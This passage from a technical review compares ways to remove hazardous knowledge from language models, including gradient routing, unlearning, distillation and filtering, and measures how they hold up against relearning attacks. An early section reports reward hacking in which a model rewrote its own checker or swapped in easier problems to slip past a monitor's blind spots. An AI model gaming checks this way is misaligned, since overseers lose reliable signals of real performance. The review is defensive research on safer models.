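A developer can also combine adapters with gradient routing. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) train two adapters on a frozen pre-trained model and delete one of them afterwards. Their method, GRAFT, targets unintended behaviour rather than hazardous knowledge, but it is relevant here because its main experiments use labels with systematic errors, and most of the experiments on hazardous knowledge do not.

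In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and software scores each attempt with a number called the reward. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that score highly. Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to get a high score without doing the task properly. Developers can use a monitor to flag such attempts and reduce their reward, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

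GRAFT uses the monitor only to choose which adapter learns:

- The model makes its attempts with both adapters active.
- If the monitor flags an attempt, only the "forget" adapter learns from it, at double strength.
- If the monitor does not flag it, both adapters learn from it.
- On separate "anchor" tasks, which usually offer no way to cheat, only the "retain" adapter is active and learns.

With the doubling, the model learns about as much from a flagged attempt as it would if both adapters had learned from it. Without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged cheating less than unflagged cheating, so the monitor would in effect change the reward.

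The researchers also change how the software compares attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of unflagged attempts) ÷ standard deviation of all the rewards

A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Attempts flagged as cheating tend to have high rewards, so including them in the mean reward would give most of the attempts that train the retain adapter a negative advantage. The researchers found that this made the adapter's performance less stable.

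### Results with a monitor that misses whole kinds of cheating

In the main test, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, plays an arithmetic game. It must combine several whole numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model returns both its solution and the program that checks the solution, so it can cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, deleting the rule about using each number once, or swapping in an easier problem. Ward and colleagues' monitor detects every always-pass check but none of the other cheats.

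The starting model cheated on 4.7% of attempts. After training with a penalty for flagged attempts, the model stopped using always-pass checks but deleted the rule on about 26% of attempts. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating. With GRAFT, the model used always-pass checks on up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were attached, but removing the forget adapter reduced total cheating to 1.6%.

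The remaining model solved 79% of problems, 19 points more than the starting model's 60%, though Ward and colleagues elsewhere put the gain at about 16 points. Training both adapters on every attempt and then deleting one left cheating at about 22%, so most of the reduction came from the routing. When only half the problems allowed cheating, GRAFT did no better than inoculation prompting, a simpler method that adds an instruction to cheat during training and removes it afterwards.

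Ward and colleagues also trained a 135-million-parameter model on six simpler tasks. In one, the model answered questions about everyday objects and got extra reward for adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor detected every word except "indeed". A model trained with penalties consistently used "indeed", while GRAFT largely removed all four words. GRAFT also produced less cheating than penalties when the monitor flagged only 50%, 25% or 10% of the cheats it could detect, but often did worse at the real task.

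The result can depend on which cheats the monitor misses. In a similar addition task, the monitor recognised "indeed" and missed the other words. When it instead recognised the other words and missed "indeed", the GRAFT model cheated about 60% of the time. GRAFT can also delete useful skills, because honest attempts train the forget adapter as well. If the model cheats on every attempt, it has no honest attempts to learn from.

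### Results with labels missing at random

The largest experiment used ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on recorded programming sessions, half of which contained cheating. They labelled a random 20% of the cheating sessions, which left cheating in about 44% of the unlabelled sessions. They then gave the model 99 new tasks and told it to cheat.

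When told to cheat, the GRAFT model did not cheat on any of the tasks. The original model and a model trained only on honest sessions each cheated on about 30%, and GRAFT without routing cheated on about 80%. Without the instruction, most methods cheated on less than about 5%, and GRAFT without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT did. Each method had only one training run. Ward and colleagues note that ignoring a user's instruction to cheat is not always desirable.

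Ward and colleagues also compared GRAFT with an inoculation adapter, which *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* describes as an adapter trained to carry the unwanted trait. In their version, the forget adapter trains first, on labelled cheating alone, and then stays frozen while the retain adapter learns from the unlabelled sessions. GRAFT did better, which suggests that letting the forget adapter keep learning from unlabelled examples helps.

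### What GRAFT implies for hazardous knowledge

GRAFT's adapters are small MLPs, because Ward and colleagues found that low-rank adapters separated the behaviour less well. They suggest a reason. If two adapters add changes Δ₁ and Δ₂ to the same matrix, the model uses W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂, and for any example that trains both:

∂loss/∂Δ₁ = ∂loss/∂Δ₂

In this limiting case, both adapters receive the same update and tend to learn the same things. Low-rank adapters only approximate this case, but the researchers still expect them to have a weaker version of the problem. This need not contradict the 100-million-parameter GRAM experiment, where the data was fully labelled, so no batch trained two removable modules at once. But it suggests that the choice of module could matter when unlabelled text trains all of them.

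Ward and colleagues propose three reasons why unflagged cheating does little damage. A model that already cheats in one way has less to gain from discovering another. The forget adapter may also make unflagged cheating easy to predict, which leaves less for the retain adapter to learn. The third possibility is absorption, but their evidence for it is weak. In exploratory tests, gradient sizes did not differ clearly between the adapters, whereas they did in Shilov and colleagues' work.

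The reduced need to discover new cheats seems to explain why the kinds of cheating that the monitor missed never became common in the arithmetic experiment. Pre-training has no equivalent effect because the text is fixed in advance. A laboratory protocol that the classifier misses stays in the training data whatever the model has already learned. The experiment with programming sessions is closer to pre-training because its examples were also fixed, but its missing labels were random.

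## Unlearning a finished model, and how well each kind of removal survives further training

Filtering, gradient routing and adapters on a filtered base all depend on decisions the developer makes before pre-training starts. If a hazard is discovered later, the developer has to train the model again to use any of them. Unlearning instead changes the parameters of the finished model, which takes far less compute than a new training run. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also apply unlearning to it.

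Unlearning can look better than filtering when the model is tested immediately afterward. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU, a widely used unlearning method, to a 1-billion-parameter model whose training text they had already filtered to remove medical content. With filtering alone, the model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions was 1.27 higher than an unfiltered model's. RMU increased the difference to 4.69. Circuit breaking also beat filtering in one of O'Brien and colleagues' tests, with 16 examples of hazardous questions and answers in the prompt.

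The main objection is that unlearned knowledge tends to come back quickly when someone trains the model further.

### How RMU and MaxEnt change a model

RMU stands for representation misdirection for unlearning. Li and colleagues published it in 2024 together with the WMDP benchmark. It acts on the model's internal activity and minimises:

loss = ‖h(x_forget) − c × u‖² + α × ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

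h(x) is the model's activity at one chosen layer on text x, and h₀(x) is the original model's activity at the same layer. The developer picks a random direction u at the start and keeps it fixed. The number c sets how far to push along u, and α sets the weight of the second term.

The first term replaces the activity that hazardous text normally produces with a signal unrelated to the subject, so the later layers receive no useful information. The second term keeps the activity on harmless text unchanged. A model can satisfy both terms by learning to recognise hazardous text and shift its activity. The parameters that hold the virology knowledge may hardly change, in which case an attacker only has to undo the shift.

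MaxEnt acts on the model's output. The entropy of a prediction is:

H = −Σ p(v) × log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is highest when every token has the same probability. MaxEnt trains the model to raise H on forget-set text, so its target is a model that guesses evenly. Gradient ascent, a simpler method, reverses the usual training step so that the loss on hazardous text keeps rising. It has no such target to stop at and can badly damage the rest of the model.

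Like RMU, MaxEnt specifies how the model should behave on hazardous text but not what should happen to the stored knowledge. It also produces only one version of the model at a time, so Roland and colleagues needed a separate MaxEnt copy for each of the five combinations of subjects they compared.

### Moving unwanted knowledge into added neurons

Unlearning methods need examples of what the model should forget, and a developer may have found only some of them. Many methods also train on the remaining data to repair the damage they do. If that data contains undetected hazardous examples, the model learns from them again during the repair.

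Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, designed a method for this situation. They worked with image classifiers and corrupted 1,000 training images by giving them random wrong labels, swapping the labels of two categories, or adding a small visual trigger and labelling all the altered images as one category. They then identified between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images for the unlearning method.

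The harm done by corrupted images that were missed depends on the kind of corruption. A random wrong label mostly harms the model's answer for that image. A trigger is a regular pattern, so the model can learn it from a few examples and apply it to every image that carries it. Retraining from scratch without the corrupted images that were found therefore fails more abruptly on triggers than on random labels. Data filtering is the same procedure and could fail in the same way, because documents on one hazardous subject also have a lot in common.

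REM avoids retraining from scratch. It starts from the corrupted model and works as follows:

1. It adds randomly initialised neurons to the network.
2. It pushes the original neurons away from the wrong labels on the found images until accuracy on those labels falls below a threshold. This step uses negative preference optimisation (NPO), a variant of gradient ascent that measures the change against a reference copy of the model to avoid runaway damage. It uses none of the other training data, so it cannot teach the unfound corruption again, but it makes the model worse in general.
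3. It repairs the model by training the enlarged network on all the data. Each image passes through every original neuron and its own random selection of the new ones. The found images all share one selection, which becomes a channel for the corruption. NPO keeps acting on the original neurons during the repair.
4. After repeating the second and third steps for several passes, it deletes the new neurons.

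REM has to clear the corruption from the original neurons before the repair begins. Otherwise the network would keep using those neurons instead of storing the corruption in the new ones. In a test with triggers, where half the corrupted images had been identified for REM, the original neurons at first gave the wrong label on 99% of the corrupted images. After five passes, the rate was about 10%, which is chance with ten categories.

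Schoepf and colleagues scored each method on how often the resulting model labelled corrupted images correctly and how accurate it was on clean test images. The combined score below is the product of the two, averaged over the three kinds of corruption and ten discovery rates. The first three columns of figures come from a small convolutional network (ResNet-9) trained on a collection of small photographs (CIFAR-10). The last column comes from a vision transformer trained on photographs of house numbers.

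| Method | Corrupted images labelled correctly | Accuracy on clean images | Combined score, ResNet-9 | Combined score, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% | 31.7 | 51.0 |
| Retraining without the found images | 53.6% | 90.5% | 48.5 | 56.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% | 55.5 | 67.1 |
| NPO alone | 64.8% | 87.6% | 56.4 | 65.6 |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% | 73.4 | 73.3 |

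REM kept its accuracy on clean images, while NPO and gradient ascent each lost a few points. The redirection accounts for only a small part of REM's lead over NPO on the photographs. Replacing the redirection with ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining data lowered REM's combined score from 73.4 to 69.8, compared with 56.4 for NPO alone.

Shilov and colleagues cite REM alongside the original gradient routing as evidence that confining knowledge to removable parameters works better than filtering when labels are missing. The two results support each other only loosely, because REM was tested only on image classifiers. A model can return to the correct label for a mislabelled photograph, but a true statement about growing a virus has no correct version to restore. The repair step also trains on the full training set. For a language model, one pass over the whole corpus would take about as much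 compute as pre-training, so a developer would presumably have to use a sample. The scores above describe the model immediately after deletion, so they do not show how quickly further training would bring the corruption back.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

If unlearning leaves knowledge in a model's parameters, a developer could use distillation to keep the model's new behaviour and discard the parameters. Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one, the teacher. A teacher that has unlearned virology no longer reveals it in its outputs, and the student starts from random parameters, so the student has no leftover virology for an attacker to revive.

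Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this approach in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. O'Brien and colleagues report that the study used students of up to 500 million parameters and, like *Deep Ignorance*, concluded that models which never acquire the knowledge are hard to tamper with. The developer can still act on a hazard found after the original training run, but training a student takes far more compute than adjusting the teacher, which removes much of unlearning's appeal. A student can also learn any hazardous knowledge that still shows in the teacher's outputs.

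### Keeping the change away from harmless knowledge

Other researchers have worked on the harm that unlearning does to neighbouring subjects. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, uses a low-rank adapter to suppress hazardous knowledge, then merges the adapter permanently into the model. When adapters are used with a filtered base model, by contrast, attaching one adds the knowledge.

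The method starts with harmless questions that closely resemble hazardous ones, such as a request for help checking a security patch. It records the internal activity these questions produce and finds the main directions in which that activity varies. If the columns of a matrix V hold those directions, the projector P = I − VVᵀ removes them from any input. The adapter sees only what is left:

W′ = W + s × BAP

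W is the original weight matrix, B and A are the adapter's two thin matrices, and s is a fixed scale. For an input h that lies entirely along the protected directions, Ph = 0, so W′h = Wh and the layer's output does not change. Real harmless inputs lie mostly, but not entirely, along those directions, which in the main tests covered 95% of the activity from the harmless questions. Ronchetti then trained the adapter by gradient ascent on 800 passages about hacking, changing only the attention output weights in the last quarter of the layers.

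Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, answered 3.9% of hazardous questions after the change, down from 22.5%, and still answered every harmless counterpart. Its score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, so the method had mostly made the model refuse more. SmolLM3-3B almost never refused before or after the change. Granite-4.2-3B's WMDP score fell by about ten points, to 28.1%, but its score on MMLU, a general test, fell by twenty.

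These small changes undermine the paper's claim of resistance to relearning. Ronchetti fine-tuned the Qwen model for 100 steps on other hacking passages. An ordinary adapter without the projector had cut the WMDP score from the unmodified model's 49.4% to 47.3%, and the model regained half of that loss within 30 steps. With the projected adapter, the score started at 48.2% and did not rise. But a full recovery would have added only 1.2 percentage points, and the standard error of a single score on the 1,987 questions is about 1.1 points. The comparison also left out RMU and other established unlearning methods.

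Refusals gained this way were also easier to bypass with a different prompt. Starting the prompt with one harmless question and its answer raised the share of hazardous questions that the modified Qwen model answered from 1.5% to 15.8%. For the unmodified model, the share rose from 17.9% to 37.4%.

### Relearning biology on Wikipedia

The best direct comparison of unlearning, filtering and gradient routing is Shilov and colleagues' relearning test on the Wikipedia models, which measured how much further training each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on biology. The model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens. The model whose filter removed only biology articles needed 325 steps and 85 million tokens. The strictly filtered model, whose filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental articles, needed 350 steps and 92 million tokens, and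 so did the model trained with SGTM, the gradient routing method.

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7-billion-token training corpus, or about 137 million tokens. The attacker needed about two-thirds that much biology text against SGTM and the strict filter, but less than a tenth as much against RMU.

SGTM's general knowledge was somewhat worse than the filtered models', which could explain some of its resistance. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with filtered models they had stopped training early, when their general-knowledge loss was about the same as SGTM's or slightly higher.

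SGTM then took about as long as the model with the biology-only filter to reach the unfiltered loss, and it stayed ahead of the strictly filtered model for only about the first 100 steps. So general weakness does not account for SGTM's resistance, but the check is no evidence that SGTM resists fine-tuning better than filtering does. SGTM's loss on biology at first fell faster than that of the model with the biology-only filter, and then the two loss curves merged. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that SGTM had removed some biology only superficially and that the rest was harder to recover.

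### Relearning with a fixed budget

Roland and colleagues gave every model the same small amount of forget-set text and recorded how much it recovered. For the children's stories, the compute ratios on removed topics were:

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered base plus adapters (FT-LoRA) | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

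MaxEnt ended with a ratio close to 1, the unfiltered baseline's ratio. Fine-tuning raised the ratios of the other three methods by 0.08 or 0.09. The adapters ended with a lower ratio mainly because they started with a lower one.

The contrast was clearer at 800 million parameters. On virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, MaxEnt's ratio was low before fine-tuning and high afterwards, so a developer who skipped the relearning test would have thought the removal had worked. GRAM and the adapters resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. As models grew to 5 billion parameters, fine-tuning restored less of what filtering, GRAM and the adapters had removed, though the attacker's fixed budget also shrank relative to the training data.

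### Three hundred million tokens of hazardous biology

The longest attack was on the *Deep Ignorance* models. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on two passes through the WMDP collection of papers related to biological weapons, or about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. They attacked each model with both full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters, and tested it with hazardous questions instead of measuring its loss.

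The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. A customer who adapts an unlearned model to a new task could therefore restore dangerous knowledge by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the models by directly altering their internal activity as the models answered questions. On multiple-choice questions, the attack worked surprisingly well on the filtered models, and circuit breaking combined with a form of adversarial training resisted it better. Filtering resisted it better on the cloze questions, where the model never sees the options together. Because of this difference, the researchers suspect the attack improved the models' test-taking more than their knowledge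 of biology. Applying circuit breaking to a filtered model gave more protection than either method alone.

They are cautious about what the 300 million tokens mean. Anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be harder to get than compute, and note that the WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000 to put together. A collection with real instructions for weapons might cost more and need rarer expertise. However, nobody knows how the effort put into such a collection relates to how well fine-tuning on it works.

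### Suppression during pre-training

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, combines filtering with unlearning. The developer filters the corpus and sets aside the removed documents that the classifier scored highest. While pre-training the model on the filtered text, the developer periodically applies a step of gradient ascent on those documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. Ordinary training between these steps repairs much of the incidental damage.

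In the main experiments, the filter removed the most medical documents, up to 20% of the corpus by tokens. The ascent steps used the top 5%. The researchers took one such step for every 50 ordinary steps, at five times the usual learning rate, or three times in the largest model. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed articles and counted the tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed articles. The figures are in millions of tokens:

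| Model size | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering documents, then RMU | DETER | DETER relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

Token filtering was more resistant than document filtering at every size, but only about twice as resistant in the largest model. RMU added little resistance, although it started from the same filtered model as DETER and used as many medical tokens. The timing of the suppression therefore seems to matter, but Glarou and Jaggi do not yet know why. Starting suppression late in pre-training gave somewhat more resistance than starting at the beginning, but made the model somewhat worse at biology.

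DETER reduced general ability only slightly. At 1 billion parameters, its loss on general web text was 0.01 above the unfiltered model's, while the filtered model's was 0.02 below. Biology performance fell more, with the loss on correct answers to biology questions rising by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone.

A high loss can be weak evidence of lasting removal, as one of the side experiments shows. An optimiser, which applies the updates in training, keeps running averages of past gradients. DETER keeps separate averages for ordinary training and for suppression. When Glarou and Jaggi used one set for both in a 113-million-parameter model, the loss on medical text rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47, which looked like far better removal. But almost all of the extra loss disappeared in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the model then took about as many tokens to recover as the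 one with separate averages. Sharing the averages also ruined the model's performance on biology.

Even with the claimed 20-fold increase in fine-tuning, an attacker needs only two million tokens, or 0.01% of the largest model's pre-training data. Models trained with every method in the study, including DETER, eventually reached the unfiltered model's loss. The researchers trained one model per setting and changed the suppression strength for the largest, so it is uncertain exactly how resistance to fine-tuning grows with model size. On medical questions, DETER's lead over token filtering had disappeared by the end in the two largest models, which the researchers attacked for longer.

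Labelling errors could harm DETER in two ways. If the classifier misses a medical document, the model learns from it during ordinary training, and the ascent steps can counter this only if their effect spreads beyond the documents they use. If the classifier flags a harmless document with high confidence, the model loses that document as training data and may also learn to predict similar text badly. Glarou and Jaggi describe both risks but do not vary label quality.

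### Why the token counts differ so much

Document filtering withstood 0.1 million tokens of further training in the DETER study, 85 million on Wikipedia, and up to 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Most of the difference probably comes from what the attacker had to achieve rather than from the quality of the filters.

In the DETER study, even the unfiltered model had learned medicine from educational web pages rather than PubMed. The attacker then trained and tested the models on PubMed, so a filtered model could close much of the gap just by learning the abbreviations, section headings and statistical phrases of medical journals, which may not take much text. In the Wikipedia test, the unfiltered model had already trained on a great many articles of the kind being tested, so its performance was much harder to match. *Deep Ignorance* tested answers to specific questions, and learning a new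 style would hardly improve those answers.

The ranking of methods within each study is more useful than any of the counts. Unlearning lost its effect soonest in every study that compared an established unlearning method with filtering and used an unfiltered model as the benchmark. Gradient routing and adapters held up about as well as filtering, and DETER lasted longer than filtering in its only study. DETER has not yet been compared directly with SGTM.

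### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

An attacker can avoid fine-tuning by supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt, as Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. A model with a search tool could fetch the relevant document itself.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote them from the abstracts of hazard-related papers, with instructions to make each question hard for a non-expert but trivial for someone who had the abstract. Like the unfiltered model, the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, so they could still read and reason about biology even though they lacked the facts.

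This limit should apply to any method that removes knowledge. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness, though they did not test it. GRAM and adapters on a filtered base are designed to imitate a filtered model, so they would probably share it. The remaining protection depends on how hard the document is to find and whether an attacker without expertise would recognise it.

Unlearning has an advantage over filtering when the hazardous information is in the prompt. Circuit breaking disrupts the model's internal activity whenever it processes such material, whatever the source. Filtered models with circuit breaking added often failed the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But this defence failed when O'Brien and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on hazardous text and then supplied the abstracts in the prompt. No other defence in the study withstood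 that combination either.

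## When labels are missing or wrong at random

Researchers have the most control over labelling errors when they start with a correctly labelled dataset and hide some labels at random. They then know how much of the forget set each method missed, and can compare methods at the same level of error. Three studies of gradient routing did this. In all three, when labels were missing, models trained with gradient routing forgot more than models trained on filtered data, though their other capabilities usually got worse. But the filters in these studies removed only labelled examples, so they were weaker than the filters a developer would probably use.

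### Tree stories with hidden labels

The earliest test used the 28-million-parameter model whose forget set was children's stories about trees and forests. Cloud and colleagues labelled only some of those stories and mixed the rest into the retain set, so every method treated the unlabelled ones as harmless. For each setting, they trained at least five models on 400,000 stories each. They measured how much each method raised the loss on tree stories, both right after removal and after retraining the model on 64 tree stories.

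Whenever labels were missing, gradient routing raised the loss more than filtering, RMU or DEMix did, both before and after retraining. With complete labels, RMU produced the highest loss at first, but retraining reversed most of the increase, and filtering resisted retraining best. A gradient-routed model with RMU applied to it resisted retraining better than a model treated with either method alone.

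A control model had the same extra neurons but no routing, and deleting them barely changed its loss, so the effect came from the routing and not from the deletion itself. The researchers also worried that their method might only teach the original neurons to avoid words such as "tree", since it can push those neurons away from predicting them. Preliminary measurements suggest otherwise. Compared with a filtered model, the routed model had a higher loss on the unrouted tokens in tree stories and a lower loss on the routed ones.

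The routed model also got worse at ordinary stories. In samples from a longer training run, its story about a kind girl called Lily was mostly coherent but had a few garbled phrases. When the prompt introduced a big oak tree, it produced sentences such as "So one day it got a yummy." The filtered model responded to the oak prompt with a fluent story, but it evidently didn't know what an oak was, because it made the oak a character called Bob who went shopping for thread. Some of the routed model's high loss on tree stories therefore comes from broken English as well as missing knowledge.

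### Spanish stories that the labels missed

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on a 64-million-parameter model. Their corpus held 466 million tokens of English children's stories and 718 million tokens of the same stories translated into Spanish by Claude 3 Haiku. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units for Spanish. They then moved a growing share of the Spanish from the forget pool to the unlabelled pool. The filtered models trained on everything outside the forget pool, including all the unlabelled Spanish.

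The filtered models' loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a few Spanish stories got past the filter. With SGTM, the loss fell much more slowly and had changed little when 20% of the Spanish data was unlabeled. The loss also fell more slowly with the original form of gradient routing than with filtering.

The run with 1% missing comes closest to what a developer with a good classifier might face. The missed stories contained about 7 million tokens. SGTM's final Spanish loss was almost as high as that of a filter that had missed nothing, but its English loss only matched the level the 99% filter had reached 80% of the way through training.

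The compute penalty is probably more than the remaining fifth, because the learning rate was still falling at that point in the filtered run. A shorter run designed to finish there would have reached a lower loss.

A model that is worse at English could also be worse at Spanish because it is weaker overall. To check for this, Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with earlier checkpoints of the filtered model that had the same English loss. SGTM still had higher Spanish loss, so overall weakness does not explain the difference.

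### Misses and false alarms together

Real classifiers also flag harmless text, so Shilov and colleagues ran a grid of experiments that varied the true and false positive rates. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of Spanish text that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of English text that it flags by mistake. All flagged text went into the forget pool and the rest into the unlabelled pool, except for a fixed 10% of the English text, which went into the retain pool.

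SGTM forgot more Spanish than filtering everywhere on the grid except at perfect recall, where the two matched. The difference was especially large when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. SGTM also had higher English loss across most of the grid, with the widest gap for the most accurate classifiers and a narrower one as they got worse.

Part of that narrowing comes from the experimental set-up. Each model made one pass through its text, so a model whose filter raised many false alarms trained on less English and for fewer steps. A developer could make up some of the difference by repeating text or adding more. SGTM still uses compute on English stories flagged by mistake, but the final model doesn't benefit from them either, because they update only the parameters that the developer later deletes.

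Changing a classifier's threshold moves it along a curve in this grid. Rathi and Radford's preferred remedy is to lower the threshold, which raises both recall and the false alarm rate. The grid suggests that filtering can eventually match SGTM on forgetting this way, but only if recall gets extremely close to 100%, and the added false alarms remove useful text from the training data.

The grid is a poor guide to rare subjects, though, because Spanish made up 61% of the corpus. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. The contents of the forget pool would depend heavily on how common the subject is:

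| Subject | Share of the corpus | Share of the forget pool that belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish in the bilingual stories | 61% | 92% |
| Biology on Wikipedia | 3.7% | 24% |
| Virology in the GRAM experiments | 0.25% | 2% |

If 98% of the pool were harmless text, the reserved parameters would train almost entirely on general subjects and might never specialise in virology. Real classifiers for rare subjects need a false positive rate far below 10%, if only to avoid wasting so much text. But even at 1%, about five-sixths of the virology pool would be harmless. The Spanish results don't show how well SGTM would work with such a pool.

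### Half the labels removed

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on more realistic subjects, using a 400-million-parameter model and the same mixture of general text and four specialised subjects as in their main experiment. Each specialised subject had about 20 million tokens. They removed the labels from half of all the training text, including the general text, and left the other labels accurate. They trained three models with each method.

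Filtering and the adapter method treated unlabelled text as core data, so their base models learned from about 10 million tokens of each subject. GRAM let that text update the whole network. With the modules deleted, GRAM's average compute ratio on the four subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. GRAM's ratio on core text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

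The tie between adapters and filtering is unsurprising, since both base models trained on the same unlabelled text. GRAM's lead is harder to explain, since its core MLP and other shared parameters learned from more text on the hazardous subjects. For every 100 tokens of virology in the corpus, 50 had no label, and both the filtered model and GRAM's core learned from those. GRAM also sampled the 50 labelled tokens at three times the normal rate, making 150, and its core learned from about half of them. In total, its core learned from about 125 tokens, two and a half times as many as the filtered model. It was still worse at virology once the modules were removed, so their presence during training must have changed what the core learned.

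A reference model filtered with complete labels scored only 0.92 on core text, lower than all three methods scored with half the labels missing. Roland and colleagues suggest that training on the hazardous subjects also helps with general text. That may be right, but a rise from 0.92 to 0.99 seems large given that the unlabelled hazardous text was only about 0.5% of the training data.

### How absorption works

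All three studies explain the results by absorption. The reserved parameters already help to predict a missed example, so the rest of the network has less left to learn from it. A small calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the part of the network that the developer keeps has one unit with activity r, and the removable part has one with activity f. The output is:

y = c × r + d × f

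The correct output is 1, and the error is e = 1 − y. If the loss is half the squared error, a training step of size η changes the two weights by:

change in c = η × e × r  change in d = η × e × f

A filtered model has no removable part. If c starts at 0, the error on a missed example is 1, and training continues until the part the developer keeps supplies the whole answer.

Now suppose labelled examples have already trained the removable part to supply 0.9 of the answer, leaving an error of 0.1. If f is 3 and r is 1, the two parts share the correction in the ratio f² to r², or 9 to 1. The removable part supplies another 0.09 and the other part supplies 0.01. When the developer deletes the removable part, the output falls from 1 to 0.01.

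The remaining part learned less because the error was ten times smaller and the more active unit received most of the correction. The second effect reinforces itself, because each missed example further strengthens the removable part. The numbers are only illustrative, and a real network is much more complicated.

By the same reasoning, absorption is probably weakest at the start of training, before the reserved parameters have learned much, so the method should work best when many labelled examples are available from the beginning.

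### Evidence from gradients

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly in an SGTM model trained with perfect labels. They gave it new English and Spanish stories without masking, as if every story were unlabelled, and calculated each story's gradient. Because the model has far more retain parameters than forget parameters, they divided the size of each group's gradient by the size of its parameters.

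On this measure, Spanish stories mainly affected the forget parameters and English stories mainly affected the retain parameters. The forget parameters also received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English, as absorption predicts.

The retain parameters fit the explanation less well. Their gradients were almost as large for Spanish stories as for English ones, which suggests that they should still learn a good deal from unlabelled Spanish. Yet missing a fifth of the Spanish labels barely affected SGTM's forgetting. Shilov and colleagues conclude that the size of a gradient isn't all that matters, and that its direction probably plays a large part. For instance, a Spanish story might change the retain parameters in ways that improve storytelling in general but not Spanish. They leave that question to future work.

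The measurement has other limits. It compares relative changes, and there are far more retain parameters, so even a small relative change to them could hold a lot of Spanish. The optimiser, AdamW, also rescales each parameter's gradient according to its recent size, so a larger gradient doesn't necessarily produce a larger update. Finally, the model had already been trained with perfect labels to separate the languages. The test shows that such a model would send unlabelled Spanish mostly to the right parameters, but not how the separation develops when many labels are missing from the start.

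There is less direct evidence for GRAM. Roland and colleagues propose absorption as the explanation but say it still needs direct investigation. In a summary of the work, they add that the modules unrelated to an unlabelled text learn far less from it than the relevant module does. The forget ratio of 0.60 can't establish this, because the researchers deleted all four modules before measuring it. The result would look the same if some of the unlabelled virology had gone into the cybersecurity module. This would matter to a developer who gave a customer access to cybersecurity but not virology.

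### What a leakage of 0.0067 means

When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish, SGTM's leakage was about 0.0067, because the 144 million missed tokens taught it only as much as 965,000 would have taught an ordinary model. Multiplying the leakage by the share of Spanish that the labels missed gives the equivalent error rate for a filter:

0.20 × 0.0067 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

With labels that missed 20% of the Spanish, SGTM made the model forget as much as filtering would with labels that missed 0.13%. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 as the share of Spanish missed rose to 40%. Even at a leakage of 0.02, missing 40% of the Spanish would be like using a filter that missed 0.8%.

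These equivalents measure only forgetting and do not account for the SGTM model also being worse at English. This may have made the leakage look smaller than it was. The ordinary models in the comparison had trained normally on all the English, so they were probably better language models overall. A weaker model tends to have a higher loss on Spanish too, and the formula would count the higher loss as less leakage.

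The figure also depends on having a lot of labelled Spanish. When 20% of the labels were missing, the forget parameters still had about 574 million labelled tokens to learn from, more than all the English in the corpus. Hazardous subjects would have far fewer examples, both in total and as a share of the training text, so there is no reason to expect the same leakage for them.

### Advantages that the experiments gave gradient routing

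SGTM always had a retain pool of text that was certain to be English. In the grid of experiments, this pool was a random 10% of the English stories. SGTM switches off the forget parameters while training on the retain pool, so any Spanish there would teach the retain parameters directly. Every missed Spanish story went into the unlabelled pool, where the forget parameters could absorb what it taught.

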